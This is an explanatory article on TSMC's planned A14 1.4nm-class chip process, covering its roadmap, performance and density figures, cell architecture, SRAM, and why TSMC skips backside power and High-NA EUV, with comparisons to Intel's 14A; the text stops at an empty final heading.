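# TSMC's A14 process: the 1.4nm-class chip technology planned for 2028

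## What is A14, and where does it stand among TSMC's processes?

A14 is the next full generation of chip-manufacturing technology from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker (heise online, *Global market leader*). TSMC (2025) announced it on 23 April 2025 at a customer symposium in Santa Clara, California, and plans to start production in 2028. A14 will succeed N2, the company's first 2nm-class process. TSMC said A14 chips would be up to 15% faster than N2 chips or use up to 30% less power, and would fit over 20% more logic in the same area.

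N2 had not yet entered volume production that day. It did so in the fourth quarter of 2025, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. It is normal in this industry to announce a process three years before chips made on it are available. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the factories and bring them to full output. No A14 product exists yet, so nearly every number about the process is a TSMC target or test result.

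### What a process node is

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Customers such as Apple and Nvidia have no factories that could make their chips, so they pay TSMC to make them on silicon wafers. In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to its annual report.

No factory could run a separate recipe for each of those products, so TSMC develops a small number of recipes, called process nodes. Each node is a particular way of building transistors and the wiring above them, together with design rules that fix, for example, how narrow a wire may be and how close it may run to its neighbour. Customers get the rules, along with electrical models of the transistors, in a software package called a process design kit. TSMC had version 0.9 of A14's kit ready in November 2026, as Shilov reported in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026).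 A layout that follows one node's rules will usually break another's, so changing nodes means redoing much of the design work. This is expensive for an advanced chip, so customers care a good deal about which nodes share design rules.

The N in N2 stands for nanometre and the A in A14 for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so "A14" reads as 1.4 nm, though nothing on the chip is that size. Node names once roughly matched the length of the transistor's gate. They stopped doing so decades ago, but the numbers in them have kept shrinking by custom.

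If 2 nm and 1.4 nm were real dimensions, every length on the chip would shrink by 30%, and the same area would hold about twice as many circuits (2.0 ÷ 1.4, squared, is 2.04). TSMC puts the gain in logic density at a little over 20%. The label "1.4nm-class" means only that A14 comes after the 2nm-class processes. It isn't a reliable way to compare companies' processes either, and Intel's 14A resembles A14 only in name.

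### Transistors, standard cells and SRAM

A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and the voltage on a nearby electrode, called the gate, turns the current on or off. As engineers shorten the channel, the gate becomes less able to stop the current, and some leaks through when the switch is supposed to be off.

In the 2010s, the industry adopted the fin transistor, or FinFET, whose channel stands up from the wafer like a fin, with the gate wrapped over three sides. TSMC's 3nm-class generation, N3, still uses fins. A nanosheet transistor, also called gate-all-around, splits the channel into several thin, flat sheets stacked with gate material between them, so that the gate surrounds every sheet. This gives the gate better control of the channel, which reduces leakage or allows the same performance at a lower voltage. Designers can also adjust the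 width of the sheets to suit the circuit, whereas with fins they can only choose a whole number, two or three to a transistor.

TSMC introduced nanosheet transistors with N2, the generation before A14, and already makes them in volume. A14 uses the second generation of these transistors, so it refines an existing device and avoids another major change of shape, which would bring new manufacturing problems.

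Chip engineers describe what a circuit should do, and software assembles it from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a logic gate or a one-bit store. The library offers several versions of each function, because a cell with larger transistors switches faster but takes more room and power. In TSMC's older N3 generation, for example, a design may need a mix of three-fin and two-fin cells to reach its target speed. According to TSMC, moving that design to N3X, a faster variant, allows it to use two-fin cells throughout and saves 9% of the area at the same speed. A14's cell system, NanoFlex Pro, lets designers mix fast cells with smaller, lower-power ones more closely than before.

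SRAM, the fast memory used for caches, also takes up much of a processor. An SRAM cell normally has six transistors and holds one bit for as long as the power stays on. A chip contains many millions of these cells, and in recent generations they have shrunk more slowly than logic. One density figure therefore cannot describe a whole chip, and TSMC publishes two. Logic density covers only logic circuits, while chip density refers to a notional chip of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuitry, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

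### Speed, power and density

Customers judge a process by its density, speed and power use. Density determines how many circuits fit on a chip, or how many chips fit on a wafer, so it directly affects cost. Speed is how fast the circuits can switch. Power use affects a phone's battery life, and in a data center it determines how much heat the cooling must remove and how many chips a given electricity supply can run.

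TSMC always joins its speed and power figures with an "or", and readers often drop it. The reason for the "or" lies in how a chip uses energy. The power that goes into switching is roughly

P = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of circuits that switch on each tick of the clock, C the electrical capacitance they have to charge, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Voltage and frequency depend on each other, because a transistor needs a higher voltage to switch faster.

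If a new process's transistors can reach the old clock speed at a lower voltage, a designer can keep that speed and save power. Since voltage is squared in the formula, a 10% cut in voltage alone reduces switching power by 19%. The designer can instead raise the voltage and clock speed until the chip draws as much power as its predecessor but runs faster. TSMC's figures for A14 are up to 30% less power at the same speed, or up to 15% more speed at the same power. A chip can have some of each improvement, but no chip will be 15% faster and also use 30% less power.

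The density gain is additional, but a designer who prioritises speed will use more of the large, fast cells, so the chip will have fewer circuits per square millimetre than the headline figure.

### The roadmap through 2029

TSMC updated its plans at the same symposium a year later, in April 2026. The table lists the processes relevant to A14, and its last column concerns the power wiring. A conventional chip delivers power to the transistors from the front of the wafer, through the same metal layers that carry signals, while a chip with backside power delivers it from the back.

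| Process | Volume production | Nanosheet generation | Power delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | since late 2025 | first | front |
| N2P | 2026 | first | front |
| A16 | 2027 | first | back |
| **A14** | **2028** | **second** | **front** |
| A13 | 2029 | second | front |
| A12 | 2029 | second | back |

Most of these entries follow Tom's Hardware's account of the roadmap. The year for N2P, an improved N2 with the same design rules, comes from Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029* (2026). At the end of April 2026, Nenni's *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026* (2026) still described N2P as on its way to volume production.

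TSMC plans to begin risk production of A14 in the second half of 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產* from TSMC's forum in Munich in November 2026. During risk production, the factory already runs customers' wafers, but TSMC has not finished qualifying the process, so early customers risk poor yield (too few working chips) or late changes. Volume production is regular manufacturing for sale.

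Each year in the table is when a process begins to ramp up, and volume production starts small. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, but the 2nm generation brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to 张, 8% in the third.

The April roadmap changed one date, moving A16 to 2027. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS had reported late 2026 as the target for both N2P and A16. Kevin Zhang, the TSMC executive in charge of business development, told reporters that A16 would still be ready in 2026, and that the company had matched the roadmap date to when customers would ramp up their products. Tom's Hardware called the change a slip, which is fair as far as the date goes. Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029*, a summary of the Munich presentation from 3 December 2026, still gives the April dates: A16 in 2027, A14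 in 2028, and A13 and A12 in 2029.

### Two tracks

The table is easier to understand as two lists. *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U* (Van Gerven, 2026) describes a new process every year for consumer electronics and every two years for high-performance computing. Tom's Hardware places N2, N2P, A14 and A13 in the first group, for phones and PCs, and A16 and A12 in the second, for AI and other data-center chips.

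The split reflects a change in TSMC's revenue. Smartphones used to bring in most of it, but in the second quarter of 2026 they accounted for 22%, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, accounted for 66%. Phone makers also have different needs from companies building data-center processors. They release new models every year, watch the cost of each chip, and want to reuse as much of the previous year's design as possible, so modest yearly improvements suit them. Data-center chip companies will accept a more expensive process and a longer wait if the performance gain is large enough. Their chips also draw very heavy currents, and A16 and A12 both address that problem with backside power.

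A14 is the consumer track's premium process for 2028. TSMC also plans to offer N2U that year, a final refinement of the 2nm family that stays compatible with N2P designs and offers 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power than N2P. Phone-chip designers can then choose the smaller, cheaper upgrade to N2U or pay more for the larger one to A14. Design & Reuse's summary suggests that many customers could stay on the 2nm platform until A14 arrives. These dates give the consumer track no new process in 2027 and two in 2028, so its schedule is not strictly yearly.

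A14 is on TSMC's phone track, but the tracks don't limit who can order a process. They describe what TSMC tuned each process for and how often it plans to renew it. TSMC's website labels A14 as optimized for "Mobile and AI" and A16 for high-performance computing, and Wei said in July 2026 that interest in A14 was strong among both smartphone and AI customers. N2 already serves both markets.

### A13, the shrink of A14

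A14 is also the base for two later processes. A12 will add backside power. TSMC (2026) introduced A13 on 22 April 2026 as a direct shrink of A14, with production planned for 2029.

A13 is an optical shrink of A14, which means the factory prints the same layout slightly smaller. Each side of the chip is 97% of its original length, so the area is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, of the original. This is the 6% area saving TSMC advertises, and it lets each wafer hold more chips.

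Six percent is a small improvement. TSMC has shrunk earlier processes many times before (to make N6, N4 and N3P, for example), and Tom's Hardware observes that the older shrinks could deliver more. A13 is attractive because customers can adopt it with little extra work. Moving from N2 to A14 requires new design tools, new methods and new versions of the ready-made circuit blocks that chip companies license from one another. A13's design rules are backward compatible with A14's, so a company that has already paid for these can reuse them a year later.

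黃 describes two ways to move an A14 design to A13. A customer can carry the design straight over, with no change to the design flow, and get the 6% reduction in area. Or the customer can improve energy efficiency by about another 5% by redesigning the lowest layer of wiring, adjusting the shape of the transistors' active regions, and using a new kind of cell called VT Flex. Every logic gate combines two complementary types of transistor, and VT Flex allows each type to have a different threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on.

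## How large are the gains over N2, and where do they come from?

TSMC has given speed and power figures for A14 at least five times, and they seem to disagree. The speed gain went from 15% to 16% to 14%, and the power reduction from 30% to 27% to 23%. Much of the difference comes from what TSMC chose to compare A14 with, so the falling power figure doesn't mean that A14 got worse.

| When | A14 compared with | Faster, at the same power | Less power, at the same speed | Circuits per area |
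|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | N2 | up to 15% | up to 30% | logic 1.23×, chip at least 1.2× |
| Late 2025 | N2 | 16% | 27% | – |
| April 2026 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | logic 1.23×, chip 1.2× |
| November 2026 | N2P with flexible cells | 14% | 23% | – |
| Abstract for December 2026 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | chip about 1.2× |

The 2026 ranges match those reported when TSMC announced the process in 2025, so they are not a retreat from that year's "up to" figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025) listed 10–15% and 25–30%, along with Zhang's density figures, while the press release gave only the top of each range. Nenni reported that Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, showed customers the same ranges a year later.

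TSMC gives a range partly because the gain depends on the voltage at which a circuit runs. The company published a breakdown by voltage for N2, which used 35% less power than the 3nm-class process N3E at a higher voltage but only 24% less at a lower one, according to LaPedus in *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM*. TSMC has not yet published such a breakdown for A14.

The late-2025 numbers come from a slide that TSMC showed at a European forum. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes the slide. Its 16% figure is one percentage point above the supposed maximum, which is too small a difference to mean much, and a single value may come from one test circuit.

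### What a change of baseline does

In November 2026 TSMC began comparing A14 with N2P instead of N2. LaPedus describes N2P as 5% faster than N2, while a table in Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists it as 5–10% faster or using 5–10% less power. A14's gains over N2P are therefore smaller than its gains over N2. Because the gains multiply, A14's speed or power relative to N2P is its figure relative to N2 divided by N2P's.

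If A14 needs 73% of N2's power (the late-2025 figure) and N2P needs 95%, then A14 needs 0.73 ÷ 0.95, or 77%, of N2P's power. This 23% saving matches the figure TSMC reported in November.

The speed figures are less consistent. A process 16% faster than N2 should be about 10% faster than N2P (1.16 ÷ 1.05), but TSMC says 14%. That would make A14 nearly 20% faster than N2, more than TSMC has ever promised. A14 may have improved during 2026, or TSMC may have used different circuits for the two comparisons. Shilov attributes the November gains to A14's new "boost cells", which would be consistent with a late improvement in speed, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

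The baseline also depends on the choice of standard cells. TSMC's 14% and 23% figures compare A14 with N2P when both use their flexible cell systems. 黃 also compares A14 with the basic version of N2P and puts it 50% ahead in energy efficiency. If that means 50% more work for the same energy, A14 would need a third less power than basic N2P, rather than 23% less. The difference would then roughly measure how much flexible cells already improve N2P's efficiency, and a customer who has used them well on N2P should expect the smaller gain.

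A14's density gain is about the same over N2P as over N2, because N2P keeps N2's design rules. 黃 reports 23% more logic per area than N2P, and Zhang reports the same gain over N2.

### Is this a large step?

A14's gains over N2 are ordinary for a full generation by recent standards. TSMC promised nearly the same for N2 over N3E, with 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power, and 1.15 times the density. A14's density gain is slightly larger.

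The longer record for power is similar. TSMC says A14 is 4.2 times as power-efficient as N7, its 7nm-class process. Over four full generations (N5, N3, N2 and A14), that averages about 1.43 times per generation, or 30% less power for the same work. A14's target of 25–30% is at or slightly below that average. Density gains have slowed more. N3 fit 1.3 times as many circuits per area as N5, according to the Tom's Hardware table.

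### How NanoFlex Pro works

TSMC credits A14's gains to smaller dimensions and a new standard-cell architecture, NanoFlex Pro, without saying how much each contributes. Shorter wires and smaller transistors have less capacitance to charge, which saves power and time. When TSMC announced NanoFlex Pro in 2025, Tom's Hardware could only guess how it differed from N2's NanoFlex, but TSMC has since explained much of it.

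Standard cells sit in rows, and the height of a row limits how wide the nanosheets in its cells can be. Wider sheets carry more current and charge the next gate sooner, so taller cells are faster. N2's NanoFlex lets designers mix tall and short cells within one block of a chip instead of using one height throughout.

*Dr. L.C. Lu on TSMC Advanced Technology Design Solutions* (Nenni, 2026) reports that a single flexible cell in N2 can be up to 50% faster than a traditional one at the same voltage, or use up to 50% less power at the same performance. These can't be gains for a whole chip, since N2 is only 10–15% faster than N3E. The cell's speed gain is also measured at the same voltage, while TSMC's headline figures are measured at the same power, and a cell with wider sheets draws more power.

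Mixing cell heights wastes some space. The transistors sit in strips of silicon called the active area, or oxide diffusion, and every cell needs gaps between its strips and its neighbours' strips. A tall cell also doesn't fit into a short row, which limits how close together a designer can put fast and slow cells.

A14 changes this layout with a merged active area 1.5 cells high. Lu, who heads TSMC's work on design platforms, says this uses the active area much better and lets designers place high-speed and low-power cells closer together. Nenni doesn't give the exact geometry, but the merged strip probably extends across what would otherwise be a gap between cells, giving a transistor a wider channel without a double-height cell.

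On top of this layout, TSMC offers two kinds of cell for different jobs, which 黃 describes.

Boost cells are small, fast cells meant for a chip's critical paths, the slowest chains of logic gates between storage elements. A signal has to get through each chain within one clock cycle, so the slowest chain sets the speed for everything that shares the clock. At 4 GHz, a cycle lasts 250 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If one chain among thousands needs 275, the whole block has to slow down to about 3.6 GHz. Cutting that chain's delay by about 9% restores the full clock speed, and the designer needs to change only the few gates on it. 黃 compares boost cells to the Turbo Cells of Intel's 14A process, which serve the same purpose.

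Designers use low-power cells, which have narrower nanosheets, for logic that can switch more slowly without slowing the chip. A narrower sheet carries less current, but it also has a smaller gate to charge, which lowers the capacitance C in the formula for switching power. Most gates on a typical chip are not on a critical path, so a small saving in each adds up.

Placing the two kinds of cell close together matters because critical paths pass through a block among gates that don't need to be fast. If the nearest place for a fast cell is several rows away, the signal has to travel along a longer wire, and the added delay cancels some of the time the faster cell saved.

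All this makes the design software's task harder. It has to choose a version and a position for each gate, and every choice changes the timing of neighbouring paths. Tom's Hardware notes that designers may need smarter tools to get the full benefit of A14. A team with weaker tools or less time would presumably get less than the headline gain.

### The IEDM paper and the SRAM cell

TSMC is due to present its first detailed technical paper on A14 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), the main conference on transistor technology, which runs from 12 to 16 December 2026 in San Francisco. The presentation is scheduled for 14 December, according to *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* (권, 2026). Only the abstract is public so far.

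The abstract repeats the known figures for speed (10–15%), power (25–30%) and chip density (about 20%). Its new details are an SRAM bit cell smaller than 0.017 µm² (square micrometres), which TSMC calls the smallest in the world, and a higher density for complete memory blocks, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026).

The size of this advance depends on the size of N2's cell, for which two figures are in circulation. If N2's cell measures 0.021 µm², A14's is at least 19% smaller. If it measures 0.0175 µm², the minimum reduction is about 3%, which is negligible.

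TSMC's own figure is 0.021 µm², from its summary of a paper on N2 memory that it presented at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports the same size. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* also uses it as the reference and gives the same shrink of roughly 19%.

The smaller number comes from Tom's Hardware, which attributed it to TSMC's N2 paper for the December 2024 IEDM before TSMC had presented it. The paper gave the density of whole memory arrays, about 38 megabits per square millimetre, but no cell size, as SemiWiki pointed out. Those arrays include supporting circuits as well as cells.

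The 0.0175 figure could have come from scaling the cell size inversely with density. The table in the Tom's Hardware article lists N3E at 31.8 megabits per square millimetre with a cell of 0.021 µm². At a density of 38, the scaled cell would measure 0.021 × 31.8 ÷ 38, or just under 0.0176 µm². That calculation wrongly assumes that the supporting circuits take up the same share of the array on N2 as on N3E.

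LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports that TSMC instead connected more memory cells to each bitline, the wire through which the chip reads a column of cells one at a time. The other cells on the wire leak a little current, and if there are too many, the leakage drowns out the signal from the cell being read. With fin transistors the limit was 256 cells per bitline. Nanosheet transistors have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current, so TSMC could connect 512. Longer columns need fewer supporting circuits for the same amount of memory, which is largely how TSMC increased density by 10% over the previous generation.

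The overhead can be estimated from the published numbers. Cells of 0.021 µm² packed with no gaps would store about 48 megabits per square millimetre, so at a density of 38.1 the cells fill roughly 80% of the array. The same calculation for N7, with a cell of 0.027 µm² and a density of 25.0 by SemiWiki's figures, gives about two-thirds.

N5, N3E and N2 all have SRAM cells of 0.021 µm², and only the first version of N3 went slightly lower, to 0.0199 µm². The last large shrink was 22%, from N7 to N5. If A14 meets its target for cell size, it will bring the first comparable reduction since then.

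The gain may not carry over in full to every cache. Chip designers use larger, faster bit cells where speed matters more than capacity. Intel's 18A process, for example, has a high-density cell of 0.021 µm² and a high-current cell of 0.023 µm². The cell size TSMC gives for N2 is for its high-density cell, and A14's record-small cell is presumably high-density too. There is also less overhead around the cells left to cut than there was before N2.

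### Do the density figures fit together?

The new SRAM figure allows a rough check of TSMC's chip density, with its mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog. Suppose these are shares of the area on N2, that logic becomes 1.23 times as dense, that SRAM shrinks by 19%, and that the analog part doesn't shrink at all. The same chip on A14 would then take up

0.5 ÷ 1.23 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.2 ≈ 0.85

of its old area. That makes it 1.18 times as dense, close to TSMC's 1.2. To reach 1.2 exactly, the analog part would have to shrink by about 8%, which is possible, or TSMC may have rounded up.

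If SRAM shrinks by only 3%, the result is 1.11. Analog circuits would have to shrink by about a third in area to make up the difference, but they usually shrink less than any other part of a chip. So TSMC's 2025 density claim also fits an N2 cell of 0.021 µm² much better than one of 0.0175 µm².

Logic at 1.23 times the density takes up 19% less area, the same reduction as for the SRAM cell. If both figures hold, a chip's density gain depends mainly on how much analog circuitry it contains, and the split between logic and cache makes little difference. A chip with 10% analog becomes 1.20 times as dense, and one with 30% only 1.15 times.

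### What the figures leave out

None of these announcements includes a price per wafer, so it is unclear whether A14 will make circuits cheaper. At 1.2 times N2's density and equal yield, the cost per circuit stays the same if an A14 wafer costs 20% more than an N2 wafer. If it costs more than that, customers pay more per circuit and have to justify the expense by the gains in speed or power.

No results from real products exist yet, and the first ones will be hard to interpret. A phone processor made on A14 will differ from its predecessor in design as well as in process, with new cores and perhaps larger caches, whereas TSMC's percentages assume a circuit of the same complexity on both processes. Companies rarely sell the same design on two successive nodes, so buyers will seldom see a comparison that isolates A14's contribution.

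Outside laboratories can't measure A14's cells until they can buy a finished chip and cut it open, and volume production doesn't start until 2028. Until then, analysts have to base their estimates on what manufacturers publish. They did this even for the 2nm generation. SemiWiki's comparison, which ranked TSMC well ahead of Intel and Samsung in the density of high-density logic cells, relied on improvement figures from TSMC and Samsung and on estimated dimensions for Intel.

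## Why does A14 use neither backside power nor High-NA EUV?

A14 chips will take their power from the front of the wafer, and TSMC will print them with the standard EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines it already uses. Backside power mainly helps large chips that draw heavy currents, so TSMC offers it on separate processes, A16 and later A12. High-NA EUV machines print finer lines in a single exposure, but they cost about twice as much, and TSMC found it could reach A14's targets without them. Intel chose both technologies for its competing process, 14A.

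### Voltage lost in the wiring

A chip has a stack of metal layers above its transistors, with thick wires at the top and very thin ones at the bottom. In a conventional chip, the supply current enters at the top and passes down through the whole stack. Every wire on the way has some resistance, and the voltage lost in each wire is the current through it multiplied by its resistance.

An AI processor that draws 1,000 W at 0.7 V needs a current of 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,430 amperes. If the path to the transistors has a total resistance of 10 microohms (millionths of an ohm), it loses about 14 millivolts, or 2% of the supply, and the wiring gives off about 20 W as heat. Designers must set the supply voltage high enough for the transistors with the worst connections, so the rest run at a higher voltage than they need, which wastes power. Designers must also add a margin because the voltage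 dips briefly whenever many circuits start switching at once.

A phone processor has much less of this problem. At 5 W and 0.7 V, it draws about 7 amperes. If it has an eighth of the AI chip's area and the same kind of wiring, its resistance is eight times as high, but it still loses only about 0.6 millivolts, less than 0.1% of the supply.

### Supplying power from the back

To supply power from the back, the factory first builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual. It then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer for support and removes nearly all of the original silicon to reach the transistors from behind. There it adds contacts and wide, low-resistance power wires. In Super Power Rail, TSMC's version, the contacts connect directly to the transistors, according to VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026).

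This also frees space in the lowest and most crowded layers on the front, where power lines would otherwise run. Signal wires can use that space, so designers can pack cells more tightly and shorten the connections between them.

Intel already sells chips with backside power, made on its 18A process. Intel (2026) reported that backside power reduced the area of the same circuits by 11% and momentary voltage dips tenfold compared with similar front-side wiring. Together, these improvements allowed up to 6% higher clock speeds or over 15% less switching power.

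The extra bonding, thinning and back wiring needed for backside power add to the cost of every wafer, and each added step can introduce defects. Heat is also harder to remove. In a conventional chip, the transistors sit on a thick layer of silicon, which conducts heat well and spreads it sideways from hot spots. With backside power, most of that silicon is gone, and the transistors lie between two stacks of metal and insulation. Intel says 18A-P, the improved version of 18A, has 20–40% better thermal resistance through changes in materials and design. Heat is a bigger problem in phones, which don't have fans, than in data centers, which can use liquid cooling.

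### A16 and what backside power is worth

A16 will be TSMC's first process with backside power, which the company calls Super Power Rail. Tom's Hardware describes A16 as essentially N2P with Super Power Rail added, so its gains over N2P show roughly how much backside power helps. According to the symposium's summary of TSMC's paper, A16 is 8–10% faster than N2P at the same power or uses 15–20% less power at the same speed, and fits 8–10% more circuits in the same area. Some of this may come from the transistors, which the summary describes as "enhanced".

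TSMC compares A14 with N2 instead, and promises 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power, with close to 20% more chip density. Even allowing for N2 being a slightly easier baseline than N2P, A14 gains about twice as much density as A16 and should save at least as much power. TSMC could therefore offer a full generation's improvement for phones without the cost of backside power. The comparison is less useful for large AI chips because TSMC tested A16 on an Arm processor core, which draws far less current than a whole accelerator. A16's figures may therefore understate how much backside power helps chips with serious voltage loss.

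TSMC has not published a cost comparison explaining its choice for A14, but its descriptions of A16 fit this reasoning. Wei said Super Power Rail is for power-hungry high-performance computing (TrendForce, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware, A16's advantages come at a higher price, which matters more to phone makers than to data-center customers.

Sources disagree about when A16 will enter production. In October 2025 Wei expected volume production in the second half of 2026. The symposium's summary, published before the June 2026 meeting, narrowed this to the fourth quarter. By then TSMC had moved A16 to 2027 on its roadmap. Wallstreetcn's *Tailored for AI High-Performance Computing* (2026) still gave the fourth-quarter date in August, and reported that TSMC had finished developing and verifying the process.

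Both dates could be right if, as Zhang implied in April, one is when the process is ready and the other is when customers need large volumes. For anyone waiting for A16 chips, 2027 is the more useful date.

### A12, the backside-power version of A14

A12, due in 2029, will combine A14's newer transistors with backside power. TSMC has not yet said how much faster or denser A12 will be than A14.

A12 uses A14's transistors and cell system, and TSMC calls it an enhancement of the A14 platform. It is also the next process for data-center chips after A16, and Tom's Hardware presents it as A16's successor. The outlet estimates that A12 will improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2.

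The name of the backside-power version of A14 has also changed. Before TSMC introduced A12, *TSMC skips high-NA for A14* (van Gerven, 2025) called this version "A14P" and gave the same year for it, 2029.

TSMC is reworking A16's backside power system for A12 rather than simply adding it to A14. Zhang explained that when the circuits on the front of a chip shrink, the structures on the back have to shrink too, or the chip as a whole doesn't become denser.

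The sequence also limits how much TSMC changes at once. A16 adds backside power to transistors that TSMC already makes in volume, A14 introduces new transistors but keeps the familiar power wiring, and A12 combines the two. TSMC has not given this as its reason, but changing less at once would make problems easier to trace. Intel introduced nanosheet transistors and backside power together on 18A and prepared for the risk by first testing backside power on an internal process without the new transistors.

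### How the aperture limits the finest line

A chip factory prints each layer by shining light onto a patterned plate, called a mask, and focusing the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. EUV machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The finest pattern of lines they can print in one exposure follows from

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

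where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and k1 is a factor that depends on the coating, the mask and the lighting. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. It is 0.33 in standard EUV machines and 0.55 in High-NA machines.

With k1 at 0.3, the finest half-pitch is about 12.3 nm (0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33) on a standard machine and about 7.4 nm on a High-NA machine. The usual published figures, 13 nm and 8 nm, assume a slightly higher k1. The physical limit for k1 in a single exposure is 0.25, so even a perfect process on a standard machine can't go below about 10.2 nm.

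A factory can still make finer patterns with a standard machine by splitting them across several masks. It might print every second line with one mask and the lines between with another. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes more time and processing. The masks must also line up to within a few nanometres, because a small shift changes the gaps between neighbouring lines.

Standard EUV is already close to its single-exposure limit. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) describes a roadmap from imec, a Belgian research institute, that uses standard EUV until about the 2nm generation, when the finest metal lines are about 21 nm apart (a half-pitch of 10.5 nm). The roadmap switches to High-NA at the next generation, which imec also labels A14, but TSMC is staying with standard machines for that generation.

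A14's modest shrink helps explain how TSMC can make it without High-NA EUV. If the 23% gain in logic density came entirely from printing everything smaller, each dimension would shrink by only about 10%. Part of the gain comes from the new cell layout, so the lines may need to shrink by less. TSMC hasn't published the distances between A14's wires, and outsiders can't tell how many layers need more than one exposure. Zhang declined to say whether A14 relies heavily on multi-patterning, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology* reported in 2025.

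### TSMC's case against High-NA

A High-NA machine costs more than €350 million (about $410 million), while a standard EUV machine costs more than $200 million, according to King and Wu in *TSMC says ASML's latest chipmaking gear is too pricey to use*. TSMC has bought very few High-NA machines and uses them only for research.

In April 2025, Zhang said that TSMC could go from N2 to A14 without High-NA and keep the number of processing steps similar. He said the company tries to add as few masks as possible in each generation to keep costs down. If that holds for A14, High-NA would save little, because its main advantage is replacing several exposures with one. Zhang also said that TSMC would adopt the machines once they offered a "meaningful, measurable benefit".

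A year later, in April 2026, he extended the argument to the rest of the roadmap, telling reporters that no TSMC process through 2029 needs High-NA and calling the machines "very, very expensive". *Why is TSMC not in a rush to adopt high-NA EUV?* (van Gerven, 2026) confirmed that this includes A13 and A12. His statement also settled an earlier rumour that TSMC would start using High-NA with the backside-power version of A14.

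High-NA machines also print only half as much area at once, 26 × 16.5 mm (429 mm²) instead of 26 × 33 mm (858 mm²), because of the optics ASML had to use to reach the larger aperture. They therefore need about twice as many exposures to cover a wafer, whatever the product. A chip larger than the reduced field must itself be printed in two exposures, joined precisely along a seam. This complicates the production of very large AI processors, but phone processors fit easily within the smaller field.

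### Intel's case for it

Intel also argues for High-NA mainly on cost. At an event in April 2025, it said that printing a pattern of the kind 14A needs took three exposures and about 40 process steps with standard EUV, but only one exposure with High-NA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node* (2025). Intel said the shorter route was cheaper and could improve performance by letting it thin out some of the metal layers.

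Intel plans to use High-NA on only a few of 14A's layers. As of 2025, the process did not depend on High-NA, because Intel also had a fallback version that used triple exposures on standard machines. Both versions followed the same design rules, so customers would not have to change their chips, and Intel said its data showed equal yields. Intel had good reason to be careful, since it blames the long delays of its 10nm process on adopting too many new techniques at once.

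Intel has since become more committed to High-NA. In September 2025 its chief financial officer said it "expects to use" High-NA for 14A, as Bits&Chips (2025) reported, and by April 2026 van Gerven described the decision as confirmed. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was shipping some laptop processors with a few layers printed on High-NA machines, at yields equal to standard EUV's.

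Those processors use the 18A process, which Intel designed for standard EUV. Intel can print the relevant layers on either type of machine, so a problem with High-NA would not stop production. Cutress sees the use of High-NA on 18A as practice for 14A. ASML (2026) reports that Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA by September, although this total includes tool tests and research.

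This is good evidence that High-NA works in a factory. It is weaker evidence about cost, because Intel has not published what it spends per layer on either type of machine. It also came too late to influence A14, which TSMC announced more than a year before the first High-NA processors shipped.

14A will also have backside power. Its version, called PowerDirect, connects power straight to each transistor's source and drain, the two ends of its channel, whereas 18A's power contacts reach the transistors indirectly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry Roadmap Update*. TSMC's Super Power Rail is similar to PowerDirect in this respect. Intel has already paid to develop backside power and has it in production, so it has less reason than TSMC to offer a new process without it.

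Intel (2025) promises that 14A will deliver 15–20% more performance per watt than 18A, or 25–35% less power, and 1.3 times the chip density. We can't tell from these targets which company chose better, because Intel compares 14A with 18A, while TSMC compares A14 with its own 2nm processes. Both projects are at a similar stage of design support. Killian (2026) reported in *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* that 14A's design kit had reached version 0.9 by early November 2026. A14's kit reached the same version that month.

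### Which method is cheaper?

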